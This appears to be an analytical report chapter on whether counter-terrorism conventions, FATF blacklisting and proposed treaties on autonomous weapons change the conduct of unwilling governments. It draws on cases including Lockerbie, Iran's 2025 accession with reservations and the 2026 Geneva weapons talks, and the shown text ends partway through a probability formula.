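*United Nations conventions for the supression of transnational terrorism*, a University of Texas dissertation, offers a reason why a convention without an enforcement body might still influence an unwilling government. It argues that donors can withdraw foreign aid from governments that neglect counter-terrorism, and that a convention makes this threat more credible by helping donors monitor recipients.

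A simple calculation shows why monitoring matters. A recipient has reason to pursue terrorists if

aid at stake × (chance of losing it after neglect − chance of losing it after real effort) > cost of the effort

Suppose a government values the aid it receives at 100, and pursuing a popular armed group would cost it 30. The donor has poor information, so it cuts off aid in 50% of cases where the government does nothing and, by mistake, in 30% of cases where the government makes a real effort. Making the effort saves the government only 20 on average, less than the 30 it costs, so the government does nothing. If a convention gives the donor clearer standards and better reports, the two chances might become 70% and 10%. Effort would then save 60, and the government would act, even though neither the amount of aid nor the government's own wishes had changed.

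The dissertation tests its game-theoretic model against data on ratification, aid, transnational attacks and the survival of terrorist groups. According to its abstract, ratification increases the aid a state receives and makes aid more effective at reducing attacks and destabilising terrorist groups. The abstract does not give the size of these effects.

The findings fit the theory, but selection could also produce them. A new government may ratify the conventions, receive more aid and pursue armed groups because it wants better relations with Washington. Aid would then appear to work better among ratifiers because their governments were more willing to use it as donors intended. Aid and attacks can also influence ratification, since donors may ask for ratification before they promise money, and a government facing more attacks needs both the money and the treaty more.

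Even if the theory is right, the pressure works only on governments that need the aid, which largely excludes rich states, and only while donors care more about terrorism than about their other interests in the country. A donor that needs a military base or a vote at the United Nations may ignore a breach it knows about.

### Attacks after states joined the financing convention

The 1999 convention on terrorist financing requires states to criminalise funding terrorism and to provide for freezing and seizing the money. In *Measuring the Impact of Counter-Terrorism Financing Legislation on Terrorist Activity*, Davis examined whether attacks became less frequent after countries signed up. She reasoned that less money would force terrorists to attack less often or use cheaper methods.

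Her data cover 190 countries from 1980 to 2018, though with many gaps in the early years. She used the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which includes attacks within one country, and ITERATE, which covers only transnational attacks. Her ITERATE data end in 2016. She used a negative binomial model, which suits counts that vary widely, and fixed effects, which control for whatever stays constant about each country. She also controlled for autocracy, the quality of regulation, money sent home by migrants and earlier attacks.

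| Change associated with signing up | All attacks (GTD) | Transnational attacks (ITERATE) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 14% fewer | 64% fewer |
| People killed | 25% fewer | 49% fewer |
| People killed or injured | 19% fewer | 42% fewer |

All these results are statistically significant. The larger effect on transnational attacks fits the convention's purpose, since those attacks are more likely to need money from abroad.

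The percentages do not apply equally to every country, because the models allow the effect to vary with the quality of regulation. The World Bank scores this from −2.5 to 2.5. For the number of attacks in the GTD, the estimated ratio is

attacks after signing up / attacks without it = 0.858 × 1.236^(regulatory quality)

The 14% reduction is for a country that scores zero on regulation. At −1 the formula gives 31% fewer attacks, and at +1 it gives 6% more. This fits the theory poorly, because countries with good regulators should be the best at enforcing financial laws. In the transnational data, the reduction grows with the score, from 52% at −1 to 73% at +1. Davis suggests that financial pressure may push attackers toward softer targets. She reports that removing the interaction between the convention and regulation changed the main results only slightly, so the average reduction does not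 depend on it.

Timing is a more serious problem. Few states had joined the financing convention before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and most joined in the next few years. The bombing convention, whose membership is better documented, followed the same pattern, with 27 parties on the day of the attacks and 88 more by the end of 2003. During those years governments also tightened border controls and expanded their intelligence services, and Security Council Resolution 1373 required them to criminalise terrorist financing whether or not they joined the financing convention. Davis's models do not include the calendar year as a variable, so their estimates of the convention's effect may include the effects of these other changes.

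Transnational terrorism had also been declining since the early 1990s, before the convention existed, so part of the 64% reduction may be that decline continuing. An existing decline is less likely to explain the smaller result from the GTD, because its worldwide total rose after 2001. The rise was concentrated in a few countries, but Davis found much the same pattern when she left out Iraq, Pakistan and Afghanistan.

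Fixed effects do not account for changes within a country over time. A government that has just ended a civil war may have time to join treaties, and attacks would fall because of the peace. Reverse causation is also possible, because a government may sign after an unusually bad year, and the next few years would probably be calmer even if it had not signed. Davis measured the convention with a delay, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

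Davis did not have the dates when countries passed their financing laws, so she used the dates they signed up instead, assuming that a law usually followed within three months. Some governments take much longer, and others already had a law, so the estimates can't show whether the law or something else made the difference. Davis writes that her findings do not demonstrate a causal link. They are a good reason to investigate further, particularly in countries that were slow to pass or enforce the law after signing up.

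Joining early was not a sign of willingness either. Libya and Sudan joined the bombing convention in September 2000, before Britain or the United States, which still listed them as sponsors of terrorism. Both were trying to escape international isolation.

### Lockerbie

On 21 December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 270 people. Three years later, Britain and the United States charged two Libyans, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Lamin Khalifah Fhimah, whom they accused of working for Libyan intelligence, and demanded that Libya surrender them.

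Libya refused and cited the Montreal Convention of 1971, which covers sabotage of aircraft and repeats the Hague Convention's duty to extradite or prosecute. All three states had joined it. Libya said that its law forbade the extradition of citizens, that a Libyan judge was investigating the suspects, and that Britain and the United States should send their evidence. Formally, prosecution in Libya was one of the two courses the convention allowed. But the Libyan state was accused of organising the bombing, so if the accusation was true, the government would have been prosecuting its own agents for carrying out its orders. The convention contains no exception for that situation.

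In January 1992 the Security Council urged Libya to cooperate. Libya then sued Britain and the United States at the International Court of Justice, asking it to protect Libya's right under the convention to try the men itself. Three days after the first hearings ended, before the judges had ruled, the Council ordered Libya to comply and imposed sanctions. In April the court declined, by 11 votes to 5, to protect the claimed right while the case continued. Under the United Nations Charter, a state's duties to the Council override its rights under other treaties.

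The sanctions banned arms sales to Libya and international flights to and from the country. In 1993 the Council also froze some Libyan funds abroad and banned the sale of certain oil equipment to Libya, but let it keep selling oil. Libya still kept the suspects for more than five years.

Neither side got everything it had first demanded. Libya had said by 1994 that it would accept a trial under Scottish law in a neutral country, but the British and American governments insisted on a trial in Scotland or the United States. Their position weakened in 1998. In February the International Court of Justice ruled that it could hear Libya's case, and in June African governments announced that they would stop observing the flight ban unless Britain and the United States accepted a neutral venue. In August the two countries proposed a Scottish court in the Netherlands. Libya handed over the suspects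 on 5 April 1999, after mediation by South Africa and Saudi Arabia, and the Council suspended the sanctions the same day. In 2001 the judges convicted Megrahi and acquitted Fhimah.

The sanctions probably explain why Libya gave up the men. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, wanted to end the country's isolation, which low oil prices in 1998 made harder to bear. The concession over the venue explains much of the timing. There is little sign that the duty to extradite or prosecute made Libya more willing to hand over the suspects, since the government used that duty as its main legal argument for keeping them at home.

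The Montreal Convention did, however, affect the two stronger governments. It let Libya sue them at the International Court of Justice, and the Court's 1998 ruling meant that Britain and the United States might have to defend the sanctions in court for years. Libya could sue only because none of the three states had opted out of the convention's dispute clause. When the United States joined the bombing convention in 2002, it opted out of the equivalent clause.

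## Counter-terrorism duties imposed by the Security Council and by financial blacklists

The Lockerbie sanctions put pressure on a single state. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council used the same legal power to give orders to every state. Resolution 1373, which names no country and has no end date, requires governments to criminalize terrorist financing, freeze the assets of people who commit terrorist acts, refuse them safe haven and bring them to justice.

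Unlike a treaty, Resolution 1373 did not need ratification, because every member of the United Nations had agreed, when it joined, to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council's fifteen members could therefore make law for about 190 states. Very few of those states had joined the 1999 convention on terrorist financing, from which the Council copied several of the resolution's duties. The Council left out the convention's guarantee of fair treatment for suspects and its description of a terrorist act, so each government could largely decide for itself whom to call a terrorist.

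The Council also set up a committee of its own members and gave governments 90 days to report to it. By mid-2003 every UN member had sent at least one report. But the committee mainly asked further questions and arranged technical help, and the Council has not imposed sanctions on any government just for neglecting the resolution.

### The rush to join the financing convention

Only four states (Botswana, Sri Lanka, Britain and Uzbekistan) had joined the financing convention by 11 September 2001, 20 months after it opened for signature. It needed 22 members to take effect and reached that number six months after the attacks. More than 100 states had joined by the end of 2004. Zarate and Watson (2022), in *Lexicon of Terror*, count 189 members.

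Some of this growth would have happened anyway, since several dozen governments had signed before the attacks and parliaments often take years to ratify. But the attacks clearly sped it up. The financing convention reached 22 members in 26 months, and 18 of them joined in the last six. The bombing convention, which opened two years before the financing convention, took 39 months to reach the same number.

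It is harder to say why states joined the financing convention. The September 11 attacks made many governments more willing to act against terrorism, and those governments might have joined without outside pressure. Resolution 1373 also called on states to join the terrorism conventions, and because it had already imposed the financing convention's main burdens, a government gave up little more by ratifying. Meanwhile, the United States was offering aid to governments that helped it and threatening those that did not. All of this happened within weeks, so the timing doesn't show which of these causes led states to join. Membership of the bombing convention also rose steeply, which suggests that the financing convention's own terms had little to do with the rise in its membership.

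The jump is therefore poor evidence that the financing convention changed anything. Neither the convention nor the Council's committee did much to a government that passed no law or ignored the one it passed, and an organisation that has no treaty imposed the penalty.

### How a country gets onto a list

Seven large industrial countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. After September 2001, the United States and international bodies extended anti-money-laundering controls to terrorist financing, as Zagaris (2004) describes in *The Merging of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism*. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (Morris, Howell and de Koker, 2024) reports that FATF has 37 member jurisdictions and two member organisations. It also reports that more than 200 jurisdictions have made a political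 commitment to FATF's standards, most of them through nine affiliated regional bodies.

Under these standards, the Forty Recommendations, governments should criminalise terrorist financing, join the 1999 convention, freeze terrorists' assets and make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The standards are not a treaty, and no state can sue another for ignoring them.

Every country undergoes a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other governments and international bodies read its laws and visit to question officials and banks. They rate its technical compliance and its effectiveness. Technical compliance is whether the country has the laws and institutions that each Recommendation calls for. Effectiveness is whether these produce results, such as convictions and frozen accounts, in 11 areas. In the current round, the FATF also gives each country a roadmap of improvements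 with deadlines (FATF 2026).

A country with bad enough grades usually has about a year to improve before FATF decides whether to list it. A country goes on the grey list if its government promises at a high political level to carry out an action plan. It comes off after completing the plan and passing an inspection visit. The blacklist is for countries with more serious failings.

| List | Examples in November 2026 | What FATF asks of other states |
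|---|---|---|
| Grey list | Iraq, Kuwait, Vietnam | Consider its findings when judging risk |
| Blacklist | Myanmar | Extra checks in proportion to the risk |
| Blacklist with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Extra checks, and limits on banking and business ties |

The threat of being moved from the grey list to the black list puts some pressure on states to comply. In October 2026, FATF told Vietnam that it would "consider next steps" unless Vietnam made tangible improvements by February 2027, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

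FATF calls for few measures against a grey-listed country, and its lists do not themselves bind banks. National Law Review says that an American bank's duties come from American law, which does not require extra checks on every customer with a link to a grey-listed country. Banks may still choose to do less business with grey-listed countries. To make payments in dollars, a bank in a small country generally needs an account at a larger bank with access to the American payment system, and the larger bank may decide that the account isn't worth the trouble.

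Suppose such an account earns a New York bank $50,000 a year. If the bank sees a 1 in 5,000 chance each year that dirty money from the account will lead to a $100 million fine, the expected fine is $20,000 and the account is worth keeping. If a listing raises the bank's estimate to 1 in 1,000, the expected fine is $100,000 and the bank does better to close the account, even though no government has ordered it to. Fines can be much larger. HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012 over failures in its controls.

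### What a listing costs

Estimates of the damage range from severe to none.

| Estimate | Change after listing |
|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold | Capital inflows lower by 7.6% of GDP |
| *Do Warnings Change Behavior* | Banking and capital inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Morse | Cross-border bank lending about 14% lower |
| Rerun of Morse's analysis on more countries | Less than 3% lower, and statistically indistinguishable from zero |

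The largest figure comes from an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose which of a large set of economic conditions to control for.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, combined a similar method with a second test that compares capital flows just before and just after FATF announces a listing. In the second test, flows fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, close to the lower end of the main estimate of 1.3–2.6%. For an economy with a quarterly output of $25 billion, the main estimate amounts to $325–650 million a quarter. The announcement test is more convincing because an economy rarely changes much in the few days around a FATF meeting. But it may miss part of the effect, since investors can read a bad evaluation months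 before the listing.

The political scientist Julia Morse studied lending between banks from 2010 to 2015, controlling for permanent differences between countries and for conditions such as inflation and debt. Gaps in the economic data left only 10 of the 47 listed countries in her main model. When other researchers dropped the control variables to include all 47, the effect of listing on lending nearly disappeared. Dropping controls can itself distort a result, but it had made little difference within Morse's original sample, so the choice of countries seems to matter more. These researchers also found no fall in foreign direct investment, portfolio inflows or World Bank aid. They point out that banks consult many competing lists and can buy detailed information about individual customers, which is more informative than a judgement on a whole country.

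A typical grey-listing probably causes some loss, but the evidence is not strong enough to say confidently how much. An average would also hide large differences between countries, because a country whose few banks depend on one or two foreign partners has much more to lose than a large economy with many such partners.

### From listing to legislation

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing, and attributes this to market pressure. Her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, adds a domestic step. According to UCLA's page about the book, foreign banks cut their lending, and the listed country's own banks then lobby their government for new laws. Those banks may have no interest in terrorism, but they lobby because they want to regain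 their foreign partners.

If she is right, FATF got around governments' reluctance to take on the burden of punishing a breach. A bank that drops a risky customer protects itself whether or not other banks do the same.

Her result is harder to interpret because of how countries come to be listed. FATF lists countries with weak laws, which have more room to improve than countries that already meet the standard, and a government on the grey list has by definition promised to reform. Some of those governments may have wanted the laws already and welcomed an outside deadline. But officials and businesses in the Philippines and Thailand, for example, pressed for reform because they feared the lists, and it is unlikely that all these governments would have acted as quickly without the lists.

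A finance minister who believes that a listing will drive away investors has reason to pass a law, even if the actual damage would be small. Morse's result on legislation could therefore hold even if her estimate for bank lending is too high. But pressure based on this fear would weaken if enough countries stayed on the list and found that little happened.

### Good laws and weak enforcement

Passing a law is much easier than enforcing it. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, reports that 96% of states comply fully or largely with FATF's requirement to criminalise money laundering. Yet leaked records showed that HSBC's Swiss bank helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers exposed banks and law firms that did business with corrupt officials, organised criminals and terrorists. When researchers approached banks posing as suspicious customers,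 many banks failed to screen them properly, and those in wealthy countries were among the worst.

FATF's own ratings show the same gap. In a 2022 review, it reported that 76% of assessed countries had satisfactory laws and regulations for its standards, up from 36% a decade earlier. But 97% of them were rated low or moderate for how effectively they got banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. The first percentage covers all the standards and the second only one area, but that difference can't explain so large a contrast.

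Poor countries do especially badly in FATF assessments. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said at a meeting in October 2026 that FATF had rated 84% of the outcomes it assessed in the least developed countries as low in effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Some of those governments lack investigators and reliable records, so a low rating does not necessarily mean they are unwilling. FATF agreed at the same meeting to introduce assessments for countries with less capacity, as The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports.

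The grey list can change practice as well as legislation. The four countries FATF removed that month had to do more than pass laws. Thomson said that Monaco had seized more property it suspected came from crime, and that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had become better at identifying and investigating terrorist financing. But a government may relax its efforts once it leaves the list, and the next full evaluation can be years away.

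### Iran and the financing convention

Iran is a hard test of this kind of pressure because it arms and funds Hezbollah in Lebanon and other groups that many western governments call terrorists. Its leaders regard these groups as part of the country's defence. Complying with the financing convention would require them to give up this support, whereas many other governments only have to supervise their banks better.

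In 2016 Iran agreed to a FATF action plan, and FATF suspended its call for countermeasures. Iran's parliament approved joining the financing convention in 2018, but hardliners feared this would hurt the country's allies, and the bill stalled. FATF restored the countermeasures in full in February 2020, but Iran still did not join for more than five years.

Iran formally gave way in October 2025. Its Expediency Council, which settles disputes over legislation, approved the convention with conditions, and President Masoud Pezeshkian put the decision into effect. TRT World's *FATF deadlock shows Iran caught between ‘resistance axis’ and economic peril* quotes an Iranian analyst who thought the government was trying to reassure markets after United Nations sanctions had returned in September. Pezeshkian, who took office in 2024, had also wanted to settle the dispute. Financial pressure probably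 strengthened his case against the hardliners, but the blacklist alone cannot be credited, because sanctions had returned and the president had changed.

Iran deposited its accession to the terrorist financing convention on 29 October 2025, with six reservations. The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* records that nine states had objected to some of them by early November 2026.

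| Iran's reservation | States objecting |
|---|---|
| It will apply the convention within its constitution and domestic law | 9 |
| Its Supreme National Security Council will decide who is a terrorist | 8 |
| Treaties that Iran has not joined do not count toward the offences covered | 0 |
| It does not accept compulsory arbitration or the International Court of Justice | 0 |
| The Red Cross may visit suspects only under humanitarian treaties that Iran has joined | 2 |
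| It will handle extradition under its own law | 4 |

The second reservation weakens the convention the most. The convention describes a terrorist act by what the attacker does and intends, and forbids states to excuse such acts on political or religious grounds. Zarate and Watson argue that this gives the world a widely accepted definition of terrorism. Iran's reservation invokes the right of peoples under foreign occupation to self-determination and leaves the decision to its own security council. Iran could therefore join the convention and keep funding Hezbollah without, in its own view, violating it.

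Finland objected to Iran's first, second and sixth reservations on 29 October 2026, exactly a year after Iran's accession. It argued that making the convention subject to domestic law defeats the convention's purpose. The United States objected to the same three reservations a week later. Under the general law of treaties, a state normally counts as having accepted a reservation if it does not object within 12 months of being notified. This deadline probably explains why five of the nine objections came between 27 October and 5 November.

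All nine objecting states kept the convention in force with Iran. Finland and Belgium added that Iran could not benefit from the reservations they rejected. Iran presumably disagrees, but it has opted out of the dispute clause, so they cannot use that clause to take the dispute to court. As with Pakistan's declaration on the bombing convention, the objections recorded the disagreement but did not force a change.

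FATF made much the same complaint. In October 2025, days before the accession, its *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025) criticised Iran's reservations to a separate convention on organised crime as "overly broad". In February 2026 FATF extended that criticism to the financing convention and backed it by keeping the countermeasures in place. Radio Farda, a US-funded Persian-language broadcaster, reported that Iran's financial intelligence office said FATF had rejected Iran's defence of five of its ten reservations to the two conventions. The office also claimed that FATF had upgraded eight of the 24 unfinished items in the action plan to partly accepted.

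By October Iran had made a little more progress. It had created a framework for receiving other countries' requests to freeze assets, according to FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor. But FATF found that Iranian law still did not adequately criminalise terrorist financing, and told Iran to remove any exceptions that FATF standards do not allow. FATF will consider suspending the countermeasures if Iran ratifies both conventions and carries them out properly. Iran will stay on the blacklist until it completes the whole action plan.

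Ten years of pressure thus produced an accession, some reports and a procedure, but not the change that mattered most to the governments applying it. Those governments also had less to offer than usual. Rudaw's *Iran to remain on financial blacklist over terrorism financing concerns* notes that complying with FATF would not automatically lift American sanctions, which already keep most large banks away from Iran. By then the country was also in conflict with the United States and under a naval blockade, so a better rating could bring only limited relief.

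Iran has also learned to trade outside the banking system. Rudaw cites a Reuters investigation which found that at least $2 billion in military equipment had entered the country since January 2025, and that 97% of the transactions reviewed were settled without a transfer of currency. Still, the government kept sending reports to FATF during the conflict, so it evidently saw some value in getting off the list.

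### Opponents, charities and unwanted customers

Some governments have been eager to pass the laws that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Security Council asked for. A government that wants to silence its critics can present a broad terrorism law as an international duty.

Nicaragua passed a law on money laundering and terrorist financing in 2018, during mass protests against President Daniel Ortega. The United Nations human rights office warned that the law's wording could cover people who were merely protesting, and courts later convicted protest leaders of terrorism. By October 2022 the government had closed more than a thousand non-profit organisations. That month FATF took Nicaragua off the grey list, although it expressed concern that the country might be misusing FATF standards to suppress such groups.

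A Turkish law of December 2020 against financing weapons of mass destruction also let the interior minister suspend charity officials who faced terrorism charges. Prosecutors were already bringing such charges against journalists, lawyers and activists. The government presented the law as a response to FATF, which still grey-listed Turkey in October 2021. In 2023, FATF revised its rule on non-profit organisations to call for focused and proportionate measures. The revision gives charities a better argument, but it doesn't repeal laws that governments have already passed.

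These cases complicate the evidence that listing increases legislation. Outside pressure may have made unwilling governments act against terrorist financing, but it also gave repressive governments a pretext for laws they wanted. Both count as successes if the measure is the number of new laws.

The rules can also lead banks to refuse honest customers. FATF tells banks not to cut off whole classes of customers, a practice known as de-risking, and asks states to protect humanitarian aid and the money that migrants send home. But banks still have a reason to de-risk, because they risk a fine if they accept the wrong customer, while an honest customer who is refused bears most of the harm. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, the largest handling payments to Somalia. Somalia had hardly any banks that could replace them, and many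 families there relied on money from relatives abroad for food and school fees.

The burden falls mainly on poorer countries. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* classed only three of the countries and territories then on the lists as part of the Global North: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Bulgaria and Monaco have since been removed. Weak institutions partly explain this pattern, but field researchers found careless banks in rich countries too, and those countries are at much less risk of losing access to finance.

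### Who controls the market

FATF can put pressure on other countries because banks almost everywhere want to make payments in dollars, euros or pounds, and the United States, the European Union and Britain can fine or exclude banks that break their rules. After September 2001 these governments wanted to stop terrorist financing badly enough to accept costs to their own banks. Few other goods or services give a small group of states comparable control, though advanced computer chips may be one.

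Control alone would not have been enough. American and European governments had the same financial power in 2000, when hardly any state had joined the financing convention, but they were less willing to use it then. The system still depended on political will, but it let some governments' will substitute for that of others.

Blacklisting by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) works much less well against a state that is a member or has powerful allies among the members. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but has not put Russia on its blacklist or grey list, despite repeated Ukrainian requests. FATF members decide by consensus, and several of them trade heavily with Russia.

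## Whether a treaty on military AI would change conduct

A consensus rule also protected Russia in Geneva in November 2026, when the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tried to open negotiations on autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's expert group, describes such weapons similarly. The description covers naval guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, which navies have used since about 1980. It excludes a drone that a pilot steers onto a tank and a program that suggests targets to an officer, though the program is also military AI.

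Some weapons fall between these examples. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Guardian report, mentions drones in the Russia-Ukraine war that switch to AI control for the final approach. A person may have picked the target before the software completes the attack.

### What already binds armies

Humanitarian law applies to every weapon, including those its drafters didn't foresee. An army that uses an autonomous drone must still distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. A commander who can't predict what the drone will hit may therefore break the law even without a new treaty. The ICRC accepts that this law already restricts autonomous weapons, but says it "does not provide all the answers".

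Article 36 of the first 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a party that studies, develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and no outside body can overrule it. Only a minority of the protocol's parties have publicly described a regular review procedure. The United States never joined the protocol, and the Pentagon began reviewing new weapons in 1974, three years before governments adopted the text, so the protocol did not cause the American reviews.

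AI makes Article 36 reviews of new weapons harder. A reviewer can fire a new shell on a test range and measure how it breaks up. But the behaviour of an image-recognition program depends on what its camera sees, so a test in a desert may reveal little about how it would behave in a crowded town. The developer can also change the program after the review, and Article 36 does not say how large a change makes it a new weapon.

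### Promises without legal force

Governments have made several further promises about military AI, none of them binding. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague. The ICRC saw an "appetite for political action" in this and other events that year. At the summit, the United States proposed a political declaration, which more than 50 states later endorsed, though Russia and China did not. Under the declaration, governments should use military AI lawfully, test it, train its operators and keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. An early version also included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed did not.

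Later summits won less support from the major powers. About 60 states backed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating states supported the final declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the American summary of the meeting was narrower and left both sides free to use AI to interpret warnings of an attack or draw up options for a leader. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap.

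In the newest understanding, Donald Trump and Xi agreed in China in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA, the US-funded broadcaster. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that someone switches the system on. If China later fielded a drone that chose its own targets, the United States would have no agreed wording to show that China had broken the agreement.

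None of these promises provides evidence of an effect on an unwilling government. Supporters mostly promise what they say they already do, and nobody collects data on whether they do it. The nuclear promise probably matches what both governments already want, since neither gains from a machine starting a war by mistake. Making the promise publicly may still reassure the other side.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

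Supporters of a treaty wanted something firmer. By 4 September 2026, the CCW's expert group had spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years agreeing on elements of a possible instrument. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, records the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presenting the result. The elements describe the weapons, require human judgement and control, and deal with risk and responsibility. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted.

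Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), European diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

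On the first day, Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations continued informally. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text got shorter. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

| When | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
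| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

Russia reportedly refused both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference closed on 21 November with the last version. The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form. Their previous mandate, quoted in United Nations (2025), was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", so the members have made slight progress. But adopting a binding protocol in 2028 will again require consensus.

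Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome of the UN talks a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted that members had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

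The ICRC also pointed to a vote the previous month in the General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament. The committee has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions are not binding, but they have become more demanding.

| Year | States in favour | What the resolution asked |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | Address the challenges these weapons raise |
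| 2024 | 161 | Finish the experts' work, preferably by the end of 2025 |
| 2025 | 156 | Complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | Negotiate an instrument |

The figures for the earlier years come from the ICRC and from two publications by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups: its report on the 2024 vote and Stop Killer Robots (2025). Support held steady while the request grew stronger, which is mildly encouraging for the campaign. But the vote did not commit any state to give up a weapon, and at least some of the 163 governments were not ready to back a binding treaty a few weeks later. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but against the 2025 one, after a change of president.

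### Why some governments object

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. He saw no convincing case for preventive bans and argued that such weapons could do less harm. He accepted that humans should control them, but said each state should decide how.

An autonomous weapon might kill fewer civilians than soldiers would in some situations, such as an attack on warships far from any port. A frightened soldier may shoot at anything that moves, whereas a machine has no life to protect, and a more accurate weapon can carry a smaller explosive charge. In a town, where a fighter may look like a farmer or be trying to surrender, the software's errors could be much worse. There is little public evidence from real fighting to compare autonomous weapons with soldiers.

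Opponents of a treaty also see military advantages in autonomous weapons. The Japan Times' *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (2021) lists faster reactions and less danger to a country's own troops. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. On land, a drone that must wait for an operator's approval becomes useless when the enemy jams its radio link, so a strict approval rule would disadvantage the side with the weaker communications.

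China raised a different objection in 2021, saying it could accept binding rules once governments agreed on definitions. At the 2026 conference, China, Iran and Ukraine were among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report. But China's terms may demand little. In a 2022 working paper, it described unacceptable weapons as, among other things, impossible to stop once launched and indiscriminate in whom they kill. Hardly any army wants such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense.

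Washington proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, still looked for a compromise. The Pentagon's policy is closer to a treaty than American votes suggest. In 2012 it adopted a directive requiring that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it kept that phrase in the 2023 revision. The directive does not require a person to approve each target. The United States could accept a treaty that repeated the directive's phrase without changing its policy, but it would resist one that required approval of every attack. The Pentagon's creation of an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026 is better evidence of what it wants than any statement in Geneva.

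### Whether an enemy can see a breach

Reciprocity restrained the use of gas between armed enemies partly because soldiers recognise a gas attack at once. A drone strike, however, looks the same from the ground whether or not a person approved it.

In Libya, it has been hard to establish whether weapons attacked without an operator's order. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces there had used drones programmed to attack without "data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The campaign group Article 36, in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, took this as a sign that such weapons were coming into use. But the panel did not say whether the drones had killed anyone while acting alone, and their Turkish manufacturer said that an operator must order each attack. Experts cited by Al-Monitor (2026) said there was still no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon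 directly targeting people, though some campaigners say that armed drones have already struck targets independently.

A simple calculation shows what this does to reciprocity. Suppose an army thinks there is a probability p that its enemy has given up human approval, and then sees some new evidence. Its suspicion becomes

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × h)

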